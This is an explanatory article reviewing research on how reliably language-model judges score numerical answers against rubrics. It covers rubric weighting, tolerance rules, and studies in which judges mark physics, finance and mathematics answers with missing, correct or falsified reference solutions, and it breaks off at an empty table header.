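# How reliable rubric scoring by language models is when the numerical answer is wrong

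## How a language model scores an answer against a rubric

In rubric scoring by language models, a person writes a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry points, and a language model, called the judge, marks which criteria a free-form answer meets. Teachers have used rubrics for decades. AI developers adopted the method because a program can't score many of the answers they want to evaluate, such as a derivation, a research report or an explanation in a student's own words, by matching them to a fixed string. Judges now grade exam answers and benchmark responses, and developers also use their scores as the reward when training new models.

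A language model judge can give full marks to an answer with sound reasoning and a final value ten times too large, even though numbers should be easy to score because they are either right or wrong. Sometimes the judge has made a mistake, and sometimes it has correctly applied a rubric that doesn't require the right value.

### From the question to the total

Marking starts with a prompt that contains the question, the answer and the rubric. Some prompts add a reference answer, which the examiner takes as correct. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave all four to Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, to mark short answers to science questions. In *FrontierScience*, a science benchmark from OpenAI, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used different prompts for two kinds of problem. For olympiad problems, the model acting as judge sees the reference answer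 and returns a single verdict, correct or incorrect. For longer research problems, it sees a ten-point rubric and no separate reference, so it sees the correct value only if the rubric states it. They also instruct the judge to follow the rubric even where it believes the rubric is wrong.

The judge then gives a verdict on each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that calls the model separately for each criterion, because a judge that assesses several qualities at once tends to let its view of one affect its view of another. Each call returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a short explanation. Wang and colleagues instead have the judge work through the whole rubric in one response and report the total, so the model also does the addition.

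The model's verdicts can be wrong even before they are weighted. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a judge built on Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions about college chemistry answers, and on 80.7% after it was shown five marked examples. Agreement is harder on finer scales. In an experiment by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 76% with two possible labels to 57% with five, and the judge's labels were generally more lenient than the human ones.

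Ordinary arithmetic turns the verdicts into a score:

S = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here gᵢ is the verdict on criterion i: 1 if the answer meets it, 0 if it does not, and a value in between where the rubric allows partial credit. The weight wᵢ divided by the sum of all weights is the criterion's share of the total score. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses this formula with yes-or-no verdicts and weights that human annotators assign. The weights of unmet criteria stay in the denominator, so an answer cannot improve its score by leaving things out.

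According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric judges typically give every criterion the same weight, so the correct final value counts for as much as any other item, however much depends on it. In one set of research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, each question has 14.3 criteria on average. With equal weights, a single criterion for the final value would carry about 7% of the score.

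### One wrong number under three rubrics

In a constructed example, a question asks how much heat it takes to warm 100 g of water by 10 K, and the reference answer is 4.2 kJ. The answer under review correctly multiplies mass, specific heat capacity and temperature rise, converts grams to kilograms and uses the right values, but it misplaces the decimal point and reports 42 kJ.

Strong models sometimes misplace a decimal point. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, tested twelve models on medical physics calculations, then read every answer from the four best that his grading program had marked wrong. Three of these nine answers had tenfold decimal errors in a radiation dose.

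Suppose an answer uses the right method but gives the wrong final value. If the rubric gives nine points to method criteria, which cover the approach and its steps, and one point to a result criterion, which covers the final value, the answer earns nine points out of ten. If the rubric drops the result criterion and gives all ten points to method, a judge that applies it correctly will give the same answer ten out of ten. If the rubric instead makes the result a gate, a condition the answer must meet to pass whatever its other scores, the answer earns zero.

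| Rubric | Judge that catches the error | Judge that misses it | Points given in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine points for method, one for the result | 9/10 | 10/10 | 1 |
| Ten points for method, none for the result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0 |
| Result as a gate | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10 |

The last column depends only on the rubric. A judge that misses one such error in five would award an average of 0.2 undeserved points per wrong answer when the result is worth one point in ten, and two points when the result is a gate. The weight changes how many undeserved points a missed error adds without changing how often the judge misses one. Scores that barely move when a benchmark changes its judge are therefore weak evidence that either judge evaluates numbers well, because the numbers may carry little weight.

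An abstention can distort a score as much as a miss. Rao and Callison-Burch let the user choose how to handle a criterion that the judge cannot assess, and in their benchmark runs they normally drop it from the calculation. If the result criterion is dropped from the nine-plus-one rubric, the 42 kJ answer scores nine out of nine.

A pass mark can hide a wrong result. Wang and colleagues count a research answer as a success if it scores at least seven points out of ten. The 42 kJ answer scores nine, and it would still pass if the result were worth three points. Although the judge detected the error and deducted a point, a reader who sees only the share of successful answers cannot tell this answer from a flawless one. The underlying points remain available, and Wang and colleagues mention average points and other thresholds as alternatives. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026),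 a benchmark of physics research tasks, keeps two results separate. One is a score out of ten, the sum of twenty half-point items. The other is a verdict on whether the answer settles the research question, which depends on specified requirements rather than a score threshold.

An answer with a wrong number can receive full marks, or a pass that looks like full marks, because the judge missed the error, the rubric has no criterion for the result, or a pass threshold hid a small deduction. A better judge would fix only the first problem, because the other two come from the scoring rules and would remain even with a perfect judge.

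Language-model judges can often accept wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a language-model judge with a rule-based checker on 500 mathematics items. The judge marked 168 wrong answers as correct and rejected 81 correct ones. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. One wrong answer that the judge accepted was a malformed response that miscopied the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which sums to −50. The 168 errors are about a third of all 500 items, so the judge accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. These counts are for one judge in 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

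It is hard to tell which cause is responsible outside a controlled test. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), only 47 of 792 attempts at an analysis (5.9%) passed a program's check of the end result. Rubric scores for the same attempts differed a good deal between the models that made them, even after adjusting for how well each attempt did on that check. The paper leaves expert auditors to decide whether an attempt that departed from the expected path was a valid alternative, an ordinary error or a case of excess credit.

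### When a different number is a wrong number

No reading of the question turns 42 kJ into 4.2 kJ. Most differences between an answer and its reference need more thought.

Some answers differ from the reference only in form, as 4,200 J does from 4.2 kJ. *TinyV* (2025) lists pairs such as 10³ and 1000, or 600/7 and its rounded value, 85.71. Rule-based checkers can wrongly reject such matches. One of the 52 correct answers that the mathematics checker rejected was 0.028672, for which the reference was 448/15625. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers, whose acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one checker in its default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Language-model judges are attractive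 partly because they can ignore differences of form, but they may also overlook a real difference.

A grader needs to convert values to the same unit before comparing them. Nusrat uses a program that does this and treats gray and sievert as different quantities, even though both reduce to joules per kilogram. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also converts units first, then allows a 5% difference, and stores several accepted values where a sign or convention could legitimately vary. The judge's instructions in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) allow missing units, which is risky only when the question does not specify the unit.

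Tolerance is the largest difference from the reference value that still counts as correct. *SpatialBench* (2025) gives the two usual definitions. An absolute tolerance limits |x − x₀|, where x is the answer and x₀ is the reference. For example, a count of 1,374,915 cells may be off by 50. A relative tolerance limits |x − x₀| / |x₀|. If the reference is 4.2 kJ, a relative tolerance of 5% accepts answers from 3.99 to 4.41 kJ and rejects 42 kJ, which is off by 900%.

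A relative tolerance allows larger absolute errors as the numbers grow. Xin found that one checker, with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Answering 10,001 instead of 10,000 is rounding if the value is a measured length, but a mistake if it is the answer to a counting problem.

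Rules based on decimal places can also give odd results. Wang and colleagues tell their olympiad judge that 6.69 may stand for 6.7. The Korean benchmark compares the answer with the reference value and accepts it if the one with more decimal places rounds to the other. Read literally, this rule accepts an answer of 0.1 when the reference is 0.14, an error of 29%. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, sets a stricter tolerance for answers given more precisely, so 10.7 may be off by 0.05 but 10.65 by only 0.005.

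Writing the permitted range into the reference answer is safer. To find answers that the judge of an existing factual benchmark graded inconsistently, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had it grade each response ten times at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and read the cases where its grades disagreed most. Approximately right numbers were one recurring cause, such as 180 stars per hour where the reference was 200. The judge's instructions had required agreement to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced that line with a range for each question, so that 8,282 volunteers became "anything between 8199 and 8365", and an answer of 8,333 went from incorrect to correct. They require an exact match for counts up to 50 and for values that are exact by nature, and allow a margin of about 1% for medium-sized quantities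 and about 5% for very large ones.

Nusrat derives his tolerances from the calculations themselves. He randomly changes the decimal inputs of 300 items by up to 0.05%, measures how far each answer moves, and takes a value that covers 99% of the items. He then adds the rounding of the final figure and picks, from a short list, the tightest tolerance that covers the sum. This gives 1% for most kinds of calculation, 0.5% for one and 2% for another. He widened the tolerance for a third kind to 2% by hand, to cover rounding in intermediate steps. The procedure gives stated grounds for separating rounding from error, but errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected. Nusrat also tested the program on known mistakes. Mistakes that typically moved the result by at least twice the tolerance were rejected in 71 to 100% of trials, and those that typically moved it by less than the tolerance were rejected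 in at most 48%. In one model's answers, two errors offset each other and left the final number within the tolerance. A correct value doesn't prove that the method was correct, which is a good reason to keep method criteria in a rubric alongside the result criterion.

### A judge that is wrong in the same way every time

Self-consistency is how often one judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer again. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, and researchers mostly assess it by comparing the judge's scores with those of expert markers. Readers can easily mistake high self-consistency for evidence of validity.

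A judge might mark the result criterion as met whenever the last line contains a number and a unit. If it scored the incorrect 42 kJ answer a hundred times, it would give ten out of ten every time, so its scores would be perfectly consistent and all wrong. A second judge that detected the error in eighty of the hundred runs would be less consistent but far more useful, because a majority vote over its runs would give the right score. More runs would not correct the first judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) makes the same point about judges that choose the better of two answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as a judge can be.

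*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that seven judges, tested across four domains, scored 0.945 for stability and 0.319 for sensitivity to changes in the quality they were supposed to assess. A judge that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly stable, so making verdicts steadier, for example by lowering the temperature, does not necessarily make a judge more sensitive to a misplaced decimal point.

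Verdicts can vary between runs. Variation is a useful warning, but agreement between runs is only weak evidence that a verdict is right. Deng and colleagues graded each answer ten times and, at their strictest setting, kept only unanimous verdicts. When the choice was simply between correct and incorrect, 85.6% of the answers passed that filter. The unanimous verdict matched the human label for 81.1% of those answers, so nearly one in five disagreed with it.

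## Physics marking with a correct, missing or falsified solution

A judge can also repeat a wrong verdict because the reference answer in its prompt is wrong. To test how much judges depend on that reference, Yeadon and colleagues (2026), at Durham University, had five language models mark physics answers with no solution, with the official solution, and with a deliberately falsified one. They then compared the marks with those of human markers. Without a solution, all five judges sometimes gave full marks to a wrong number. With a falsified solution, they mostly made the opposite mistake and refused marks to correct answers.

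### Questions, judges and falsified solutions

The first set contains 771 questions from Durham exams, ranging from introductory to advanced undergraduate physics. The judges marked these only blind (without a solution). The second set contains 1,151 questions, which the judges marked under all three conditions. Of these, 350 come from GCSE papers (taken in England at about age 16), 370 from A-level papers (taken at about 18) and 431 from university textbooks.

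The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1. Yeadon and colleagues also calculated a committee mark for each question, the average of the five marks rounded to a whole number. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the answers rather than students, partly because using students' exam scripts would have raised problems of exam integrity.

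Each judge saw the question, the answer and the number of marks available, and returned a whole number of marks with no explanation. The judges did not work through a list of criteria, but most of the school questions carry only one or two marks, and a one-mark calculation amounts to a rubric whose only criterion is the result.

The prompts also differed in their instructions. In blind marking, the judge had to assess scientific correctness as an expert university examiner would. With a solution, the judge had to compare the answer with it and be strict about what earned credit, but could still credit an alternative method that was clearly correct. The stricter instructions could therefore explain part of any difference between blind marking and marking with a solution. The comparison between the correct and the falsified solution avoids this problem because the judges received the same instructions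 for both.

Yeadon and colleagues falsified the solutions mechanically by shifting a value by a factor of ten, flipping its sign, replacing a zero with another number, swapping the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or doubling the main value. If they had falsified the solution to the heating question, whose correct answer is 4.2 kJ, the reference might have become 42 kJ or 8.4 kJ. A judge that relied on a reference of 42 kJ would reject the correct answer and accept the one with the misplaced decimal point.

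### How far the judges were from the human markers

The main measure is the fractional mean absolute error. For each question, it takes the difference between the judge's mark and the human mark, ignores the sign, and divides by the marks available. The average over all n questions is

E = (1/n) Σ |jᵢ − hᵢ| / Mᵢ

where jᵢ is the judge's mark on question i, hᵢ the human mark and Mᵢ the maximum. An error of 0 means perfect agreement. On a one-mark question the error can only be 0 or 1, so for a set of such questions E is simply the share on which judge and human disagreed.

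The measure ignores the sign of the error, so it treats generous and harsh marking alike. A judge that accepts the wrong answer of 42 kJ and a judge that rejects the correct answer of 4.2 kJ both get an error of 1 on that question.

On the 1,151 school and textbook questions, the committee's error was 0.127 with no solution, 0.083 with the correct solution and 0.316 with the falsified one. The comparable error for human markers was 0.051. This is slightly too low because it compares each of three markers with a majority verdict that includes the marker's own vote.

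The paper has two versions, and their figures on these measures differ by at most 0.004. The breakdown by judge below comes from the other version, so the committee's figures differ slightly.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | Falsified solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.383 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.364 |
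| Grok 4.1 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.385 |
| Committee | 0.131 | 0.085 | 0.317 |

Compared with having no solution, every judge did better with the correct one and worse with a falsified one, but the size of the effect varied a good deal. Grok improved little with the correct solution and got much worse with the falsified one. Gemini was the best judge without a solution, and its performance fell least with a falsified one.

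The committee did no better than its average member, since averaging helps little when the judges make the same mistakes. The mean of the five judges' errors is 0.132 blind, 0.087 with the correct solution and 0.320 with the false one, almost exactly the same as the committee's errors. In each condition, at least one judge had a lower error than the committee.

Blind marking of the university exams was less accurate. The committee's error there was 0.216, and the individual judges' errors ranged from 0.202 for Claude to 0.250 for DeepSeek. Errors tended to be larger on questions with more marks, but the number of marks explained only about a fifth of the variation. Yeadon and colleagues did not test marking with solutions on the exams, so it is unknown from this study whether a solution would have helped as much on longer university problems.

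### Which answers lost the marks

Human markers gave full marks to 652 of the 1,151 answers. A judge can err on these only by marking too low, so any error on them is due to harshness. The committee's error on these answers was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with the correct one. With a falsified solution it rose to 0.474, so the committee took away nearly half the marks these correct answers deserved.

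These 652 answers account for about 85% of the committee's total error under the falsified solutions, if every question counts equally in the average. The error distribution in this condition fits this, with a second peak between 0.8 and 1.0 that Yeadon and colleagues attribute to correct answers that received almost no marks because they differed from the false reference. The large error therefore comes mostly from right answers marked wrong, so it is poor evidence that judges give full marks to wrong numbers.

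The same arithmetic gives the error on the other 499 answers, those that had lost at least one mark with the human markers.

| Answers | No solution | Correct solution | Falsified solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 652 with full human marks (reported) | 0.079 | 0.084 | 0.474 |
| 499 with less than full human marks (calculated) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Most errors on the second group must come from judges giving too many marks, because most of the questions carry one or two marks and an answer that deserves zero can't receive less. The correct solution made almost no difference to how judges marked good answers, but it more than halved their errors on faulty ones. A falsified solution reduced those errors nearly as much. A wrong answer will usually disagree with a wrong reference too, and the judge then rejects it for a bad reason.

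This means that someone who checks only whether the judge still rejects wrong answers could easily miss a corrupted reference. The fault appears when the judge marks correct answers or, more rarely, answers that contain the same error as the reference. For example, an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten could match a reference falsified by the same factor. Yeadon and colleagues describe no such match among the disagreements they examined.

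Yeadon and colleagues interpret the results as deference, meaning that the judges followed the supplied solution instead of evaluating the physics themselves. The numbers support this interpretation, but the prompt told the judges to mark by comparison with the solution and never invited them to question it. The experiment therefore shows how judges behave under an instruction that many real grading systems also use, but not whether they would have spotted the falsified value if asked to check it first.

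### Why the ranking survived

Yeadon and colleagues also measured how closely the judges' ranking of the answers matched the human markers' ranking. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The committee's correlation was 0.849 with no solution, 0.885 with the correct one and 0.772 with the falsified one. DeepSeek, the weakest judge with the falsified solution, still reached 0.589.

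A judge can take away half the marks of correct answers and still rank answers fairly well. In a constructed example, six of ten answers to one-mark questions are correct, and a judge with falsified references rejects three of those six and all four wrong answers. Its error is 0.3, close to the committee's, but its marks still have a correlation of 0.53 with the true ones because it errs only by rejecting correct answers and doesn't reject all of them. A judge that deferred completely to the falsified references would give all ten answers zero and so wouldn't rank them at all.

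The real judges also did not defer completely to the falsified solutions. Their errors on the 652 full-mark answers ranged from about 0.29 to 0.60, so even the worst judge still awarded a substantial part of the marks. Differences in the marks available for each question may also have raised the correlation. If the correlation uses raw marks, an answer to a five-mark question can easily outscore an answer to a one-mark question, regardless of the quality of either.

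A good ranking is somewhat useful for a teacher who wants to know which students need help, but much less useful for a benchmark that reports the percentage of answers a model got right, because that percentage depends on the absolute marks.

### Wrong numbers that earned full marks

To see how the judges went wrong, Yeadon and colleagues looked for school and textbook questions on which all five judges agreed and completely contradicted the human marker. In blind marking, they found 13 answers that every judge gave full marks and the human gave zero. All 13 were GPT-3.5's answers to one-mark numerical questions. They looked plausible, with scientific notation and suitable units, but the values were wrong, often because of an order-of-magnitude error, a missing unit conversion or a misapplied physical assumption.

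Thirteen is a minimum because it excludes every wrong answer that only one to four of the judges accepted. Humans gave less than full marks to 499 answers, some of which earned partial credit, so the 13 make up at least 2.6% of the answers that deserved no marks.

The two examples that Yeadon and colleagues print are less clear-cut than a misplaced decimal point. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28.0 by 8.5 m and 1.8 m deep. The official solution is 2.8 × 10⁷ N, and the answer was 4,198,320 N, which is the weight of the water alone. It leaves out atmospheric pressure on the surface, which adds about 2.4 × 10⁷ N. The other question asks how much water a man evaporates if he takes in 3,000 kcal of food and loses half that energy through evaporation. The solution is 2.59 kg, and the answer was 2.76 kg, about 7% more. The solution implies a heat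 of evaporation of about 2.42 MJ/kg, roughly the value at body temperature, while the answer implies about 2.27 MJ/kg, close to the value for boiling water.

In both cases the arithmetic is sound, but the answer rests on a wrong assumption about the physics that a judge without a solution might easily make too. A judge that redid the calculation could get the same wrong number and accept the answer. Yeadon and colleagues attribute the blind errors to judges accepting answers at face value because they looked right. That may well be true of the cases with a power-of-ten slip, but the judges gave no reasons, so we can't tell from the marks alone whether a judge never checked the answer or checked it using the wrong assumption.

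Unanimous errors fell from 13 to two when the judges had the correct solution. One of the two was on a question that involved no number, about how to compare a hot water bottle and a heated seed pack fairly. The judges accepted a vaguer suggestion than the human marker would allow.

The other is the only documented case in which all five judges gave full marks to a number that differed from the correct solution they were given. In Yeadon and colleagues' paraphrase, a host pushes a cork 2.00 cm wide into a jug of wine, and the question asks for the force on the cork. The solution is 5.76 × 10³ N. GPT-3.5 answered about 5,882 N, and Yeadon and colleagues object that it calculated the extra force on the whole base of the jug.

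The question appears to come from a free physics textbook. In OpenStax's *Problems & Exercises*, the host pounds the cork with a force of 120 N, the bottom of the jug is 14.0 cm wide, and the student must calculate that same force, the extra force on the bottom. A change in pressure spreads undiminished through an enclosed liquid, so the force grows in proportion to the area. The base is seven times as wide as the cork and has 49 times its area, which gives 120 × 49 = 5,880 N. Lumen Learning's *Pascal's Principle* (2014) has the same problem but gives the answer as 5.76 × 10³. This is exactly 5,880 minus 120, so whoever wrote the solution may have counted only the force beyond the blow itself as "extra".

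On the usual reading of the problem, then, GPT-3.5 was right and the reference was about 2% too low. Even if the reference is right, the answer would pass with a 5% tolerance. The judges' full marks look defensible, and the case is weak evidence that judges overlook a wrong number when they can see the right one. Apart from this case, the study documents no numerical error that all five judges accepted when they had the correct solution. Some individual judges probably did accept such errors, because the committee's calculated error on the 499 faulty answers was still about 0.09.

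The opposite mistake, giving zero to a correct answer, became slightly more common when the judges had the solution. In blind marking, nine answers that the human had given full marks received zero from all five judges. With the correct solution, 12 did. One question asks how much longer a 100 m pitch is than a 100-yard one. The solution gives 9.4 yards, and the judges rejected the more exact 9.361 yards. Another question asks for an estimate of how many books a library can hold, so any sensible figure should be accepted. A reference value helps a judge spot a wrong number but doesn't show how far a correct answer may differ from it. The instruction to be strict may also have contributed.

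Yeadon and colleagues single out five questions, each worth several marks, on which human markers gave the answers full marks but all five judges, when given the falsified solutions, gave them zero. A marker who believed that the final value was wrong could still have credited the working, which was correct. The false value led the judges to withhold the method marks as well as the mark for the result, as though the rubric required a correct result for any credit.

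The calibration curves in the same study can't reveal such cases. Yeadon and colleagues group answers by mark and compare the judges' average in each group with the human average. The curves lie close to perfect agreement for blind marking and for marking with the correct solution, but far from it for marking with falsified solutions. A group average can be right even if one answer receives a mark too many and another a mark too few, so a curve can look good even though 13 answers with wrong numbers received full marks.

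GPT-3.5's answers may have made these errors harder to catch than a student's would, because they were fluent and neatly formatted even when the value was wrong. However, Yeadon and colleagues found no sign that judges favor text written by a model. In a separate set of essays, the judges gave lower marks to model-written essays than to student essays, while human markers rated the two almost equally. Yeadon and colleagues could not make that comparison on the numerical questions, which had no student answers.

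### Repeated marking of the same answers

In an appendix, Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the 1,151 school and textbook answers repeatedly. They first raised the temperature from 0, the setting for all the main experiments, to 0.4 and then 0.8, with five runs at each. The average error hardly changed, staying between 0.185 and 0.197 for blind marking, 0.110 and 0.112 with the correct solution, and 0.358 and 0.369 with the falsified one.

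Yeadon and colleagues then ran the judge five times at temperature 0, because a hosted model can still vary slightly at that setting. It gave the same mark all five times to 89.4% of the answers in blind marking, 93.4% with the correct solution and 89.5% with the falsified one. Most of the changes were by one mark, including those for 100 of the 123 answers whose blind marks varied. They call this variation small, but on a one-mark question it determines whether an answer is marked right or wrong.

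With the falsified solutions, DeepSeek's marks varied across the five runs on 10.5% of the answers. Even if all its marks on those answers were completely wrong, they would add at most 0.105 to its average error of 0.369. At least 0.26 of the error, or about 70%, must therefore come from answers that received the same mark in every run, and a majority vote would not have reduced it.

Essay marks were much less repeatable. The study includes 60 scripts, each with five short essays on the history and philosophy of physics. Over six runs at temperature 0, no script received the same total every time, and totals typically varied by about three marks out of 100. The order of the scripts was still fairly stable. In blind marking, DeepSeek's rankings from different runs had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but an average correlation of only 0.15 with the human ranking. The human markers hardly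 agreed among themselves, with an average correlation of 0.054, so their marks can't reliably show whether the model is wrong.

When Yeadon and colleagues added marking guidance and five example scripts with their human marks, the committee's average error on the essays fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, but its rank correlation with the human markers remained close to zero. The examples helped the judges give marks in the right range but did not help them tell a better essay from a worse one. On scientific plots, where a marker can check for labelled axes, units and a sensible scale, the three judges that could read images ranked the work much as humans did, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.91.

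### Marks without written reasoning

The judges in the main experiments returned only a number, so the results probably understate what they could do. Yeadon and colleagues chose this format because they could not hold the amount of reasoning constant across models whose developers implement it differently. In another appendix, they tried two alternatives on the same 1,151 questions. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before giving its mark, and they gave the original prompt to DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons before every reply.

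| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | Falsified solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, mark only | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning first | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.391 |

Written reasoning cut the error in blind marking by about 42%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly more accurate when it reasoned without a solution than when it had a solution but gave only a mark. This fits the idea that a judge catches more wrong numbers when it works through the calculation. Reasoning also reduced the harm from a falsified solution, but the error was still more than twice as high as in blind marking.

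DeepSeek-Reasoner did about as well in blind marking but got worse when given a solution, even a correct one. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that its longer reasoning may have gone into comparing the answer with the reference in more detail, which would make it defer to the reference more. They did not test that explanation, and results from one company's models are weak support for a general claim about reasoning, especially since some judges in other experiments do not defer to a reference they assess as wrong.

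## Judges that lack the reference answer or disbelieve it

To decide whether an answer meets a result criterion, a judge needs something to compare the final value with. If the prompt contains no reference answer, the judge can only use a value it works out itself or its impression of what a good answer looks like. A reference makes the comparison easier, but the judge may still accept a value that doesn't match it, or rely on its own answer instead.

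### Judges that have to find the right answer themselves

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first measured how much each judge knew about the task, then had it grade answers with and without the reference, which they placed at different points in the prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding it changed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting, and the changes generally agreed with human verdicts on a subset of the answers. The 85% includes changes in either direction, so it is not a false-positive rate. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references first to find out how reliable a judge is without them.

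Judges are also generous on open-ended prompts. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong when a judge sees them one at a time.

A judge without a reference is least reliable on questions it can't answer itself, as Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found in *No Free Labels* (2025). They had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models produced 1,200 answers. Experts gave three verdicts on each answer, marking it wrong if it contained any error, and the study excluded the 14% on which they reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the answers,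 each by majority vote over five runs, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the result.

Many of the questions require a calculation. One asks how a two-year telephone lease that starts on April 1 and costs $21,000 in total affects the accounts for the year ending December 31. The lease costs $10,500 a year, so the nine months from April to December cost $7,875. A judge that counted a full year instead of nine months would get $10,500 and could accept an answer with the same mistake.

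Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which judge and experts agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives κ for answers that the judges graded one at a time. A judge "could answer" a question if the experts had marked its own answer to that question correct.

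| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. An expert reference raised agreement in every row, most of all on those questions. But Yi agreed only weakly with the experts even on questions it had answered correctly. Kappa also depends on the proportion of correct answers, so comparing conditions on the same questions is safer than comparing the two groups of questions.

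Asking a judge to solve the problem first helps mainly when it can already solve it. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers, using its own solution as the reference raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered κ from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not. This may limit the gain from written reasoning that the physics experiments found. Judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, especially without an expert reference.

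A model can write the reference, but someone has to check it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, κ over all five judges was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which the experts verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people edited to contain an error. Such errors are common in practice. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

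### Wrong answers from stronger models

A judge that can't tell whether a value is right may instead judge the answer by how it reads. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two worked solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was right. The problems were grade-school word problems, multiple-choice quantitative questions and competition mathematics. Eight open-weight models wrote the solutions, and the same eight judged them without a reference answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

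The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the correct verdict on 90% of the word problems, 74% of the multiple-choice questions and 61% of the competition problems. The four strongest judges recognized more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct. They did worst on pairs in which both were wrong, where a false positive does the most damage.

When exactly one solution was right, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the right solution came from the model with the better overall score, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker model, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four verdicts. In the heating example, a judge would often prefer a strong model's 42 kJ to a weak model's 4.2 kJ.

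Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write in a more convincing style. They could predict 70 to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the text, such as patterns in the parts of speech, without checking the mathematics. The difficulty of the problems could also explain part of the effect, because a strong model makes its mistakes mostly on hard problems, where a judge of similar ability may make the same mistakes. The success of the text features doesn't rule this out, because they may partly indicate which model wrote the solution.

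The judges could still tell which of two models was better on average, since the better model is usually right. They were much less useful for choosing between two particular answers. Stephan and colleagues got better results by having the judge solve the problem itself and taking the majority of the three final answers. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger judges would presumably make fewer such errors on problems of this difficulty.

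### References that contradict what a judge believes

Supplying a reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do so by replacing correct references with false ones. They had thirteen judges grade both true and false answers against both true and false references, using questions from four sets. For a question about the number of University of California campuses, for example, they replaced the correct reference, 10, with 126. A judge that follows the reference should then accept 126 and reject 10.

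Some of the false references were answers of the same type picked at random from the same question set, such as one person's name in place of another's. GPT-5 wrote the others to be plausible but wrong. Lee and colleagues checked that the false references conflicted with the answers the judges would give or accept without a reference. They counted a verdict as correct if it followed the supplied reference, even if that reference was false.

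The judges were mostly accurate when given true references, but many were not when given false ones. A judge given a false reference should accept an answer that matches it and reject the true answer. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed the false reference on SciQ, a set of science questions where the effect was especially large.

| Judge | Random reference, matching answer | Random reference, true answer | Plausible reference, matching answer | Plausible reference, true answer |
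|---|---|---|---|---|
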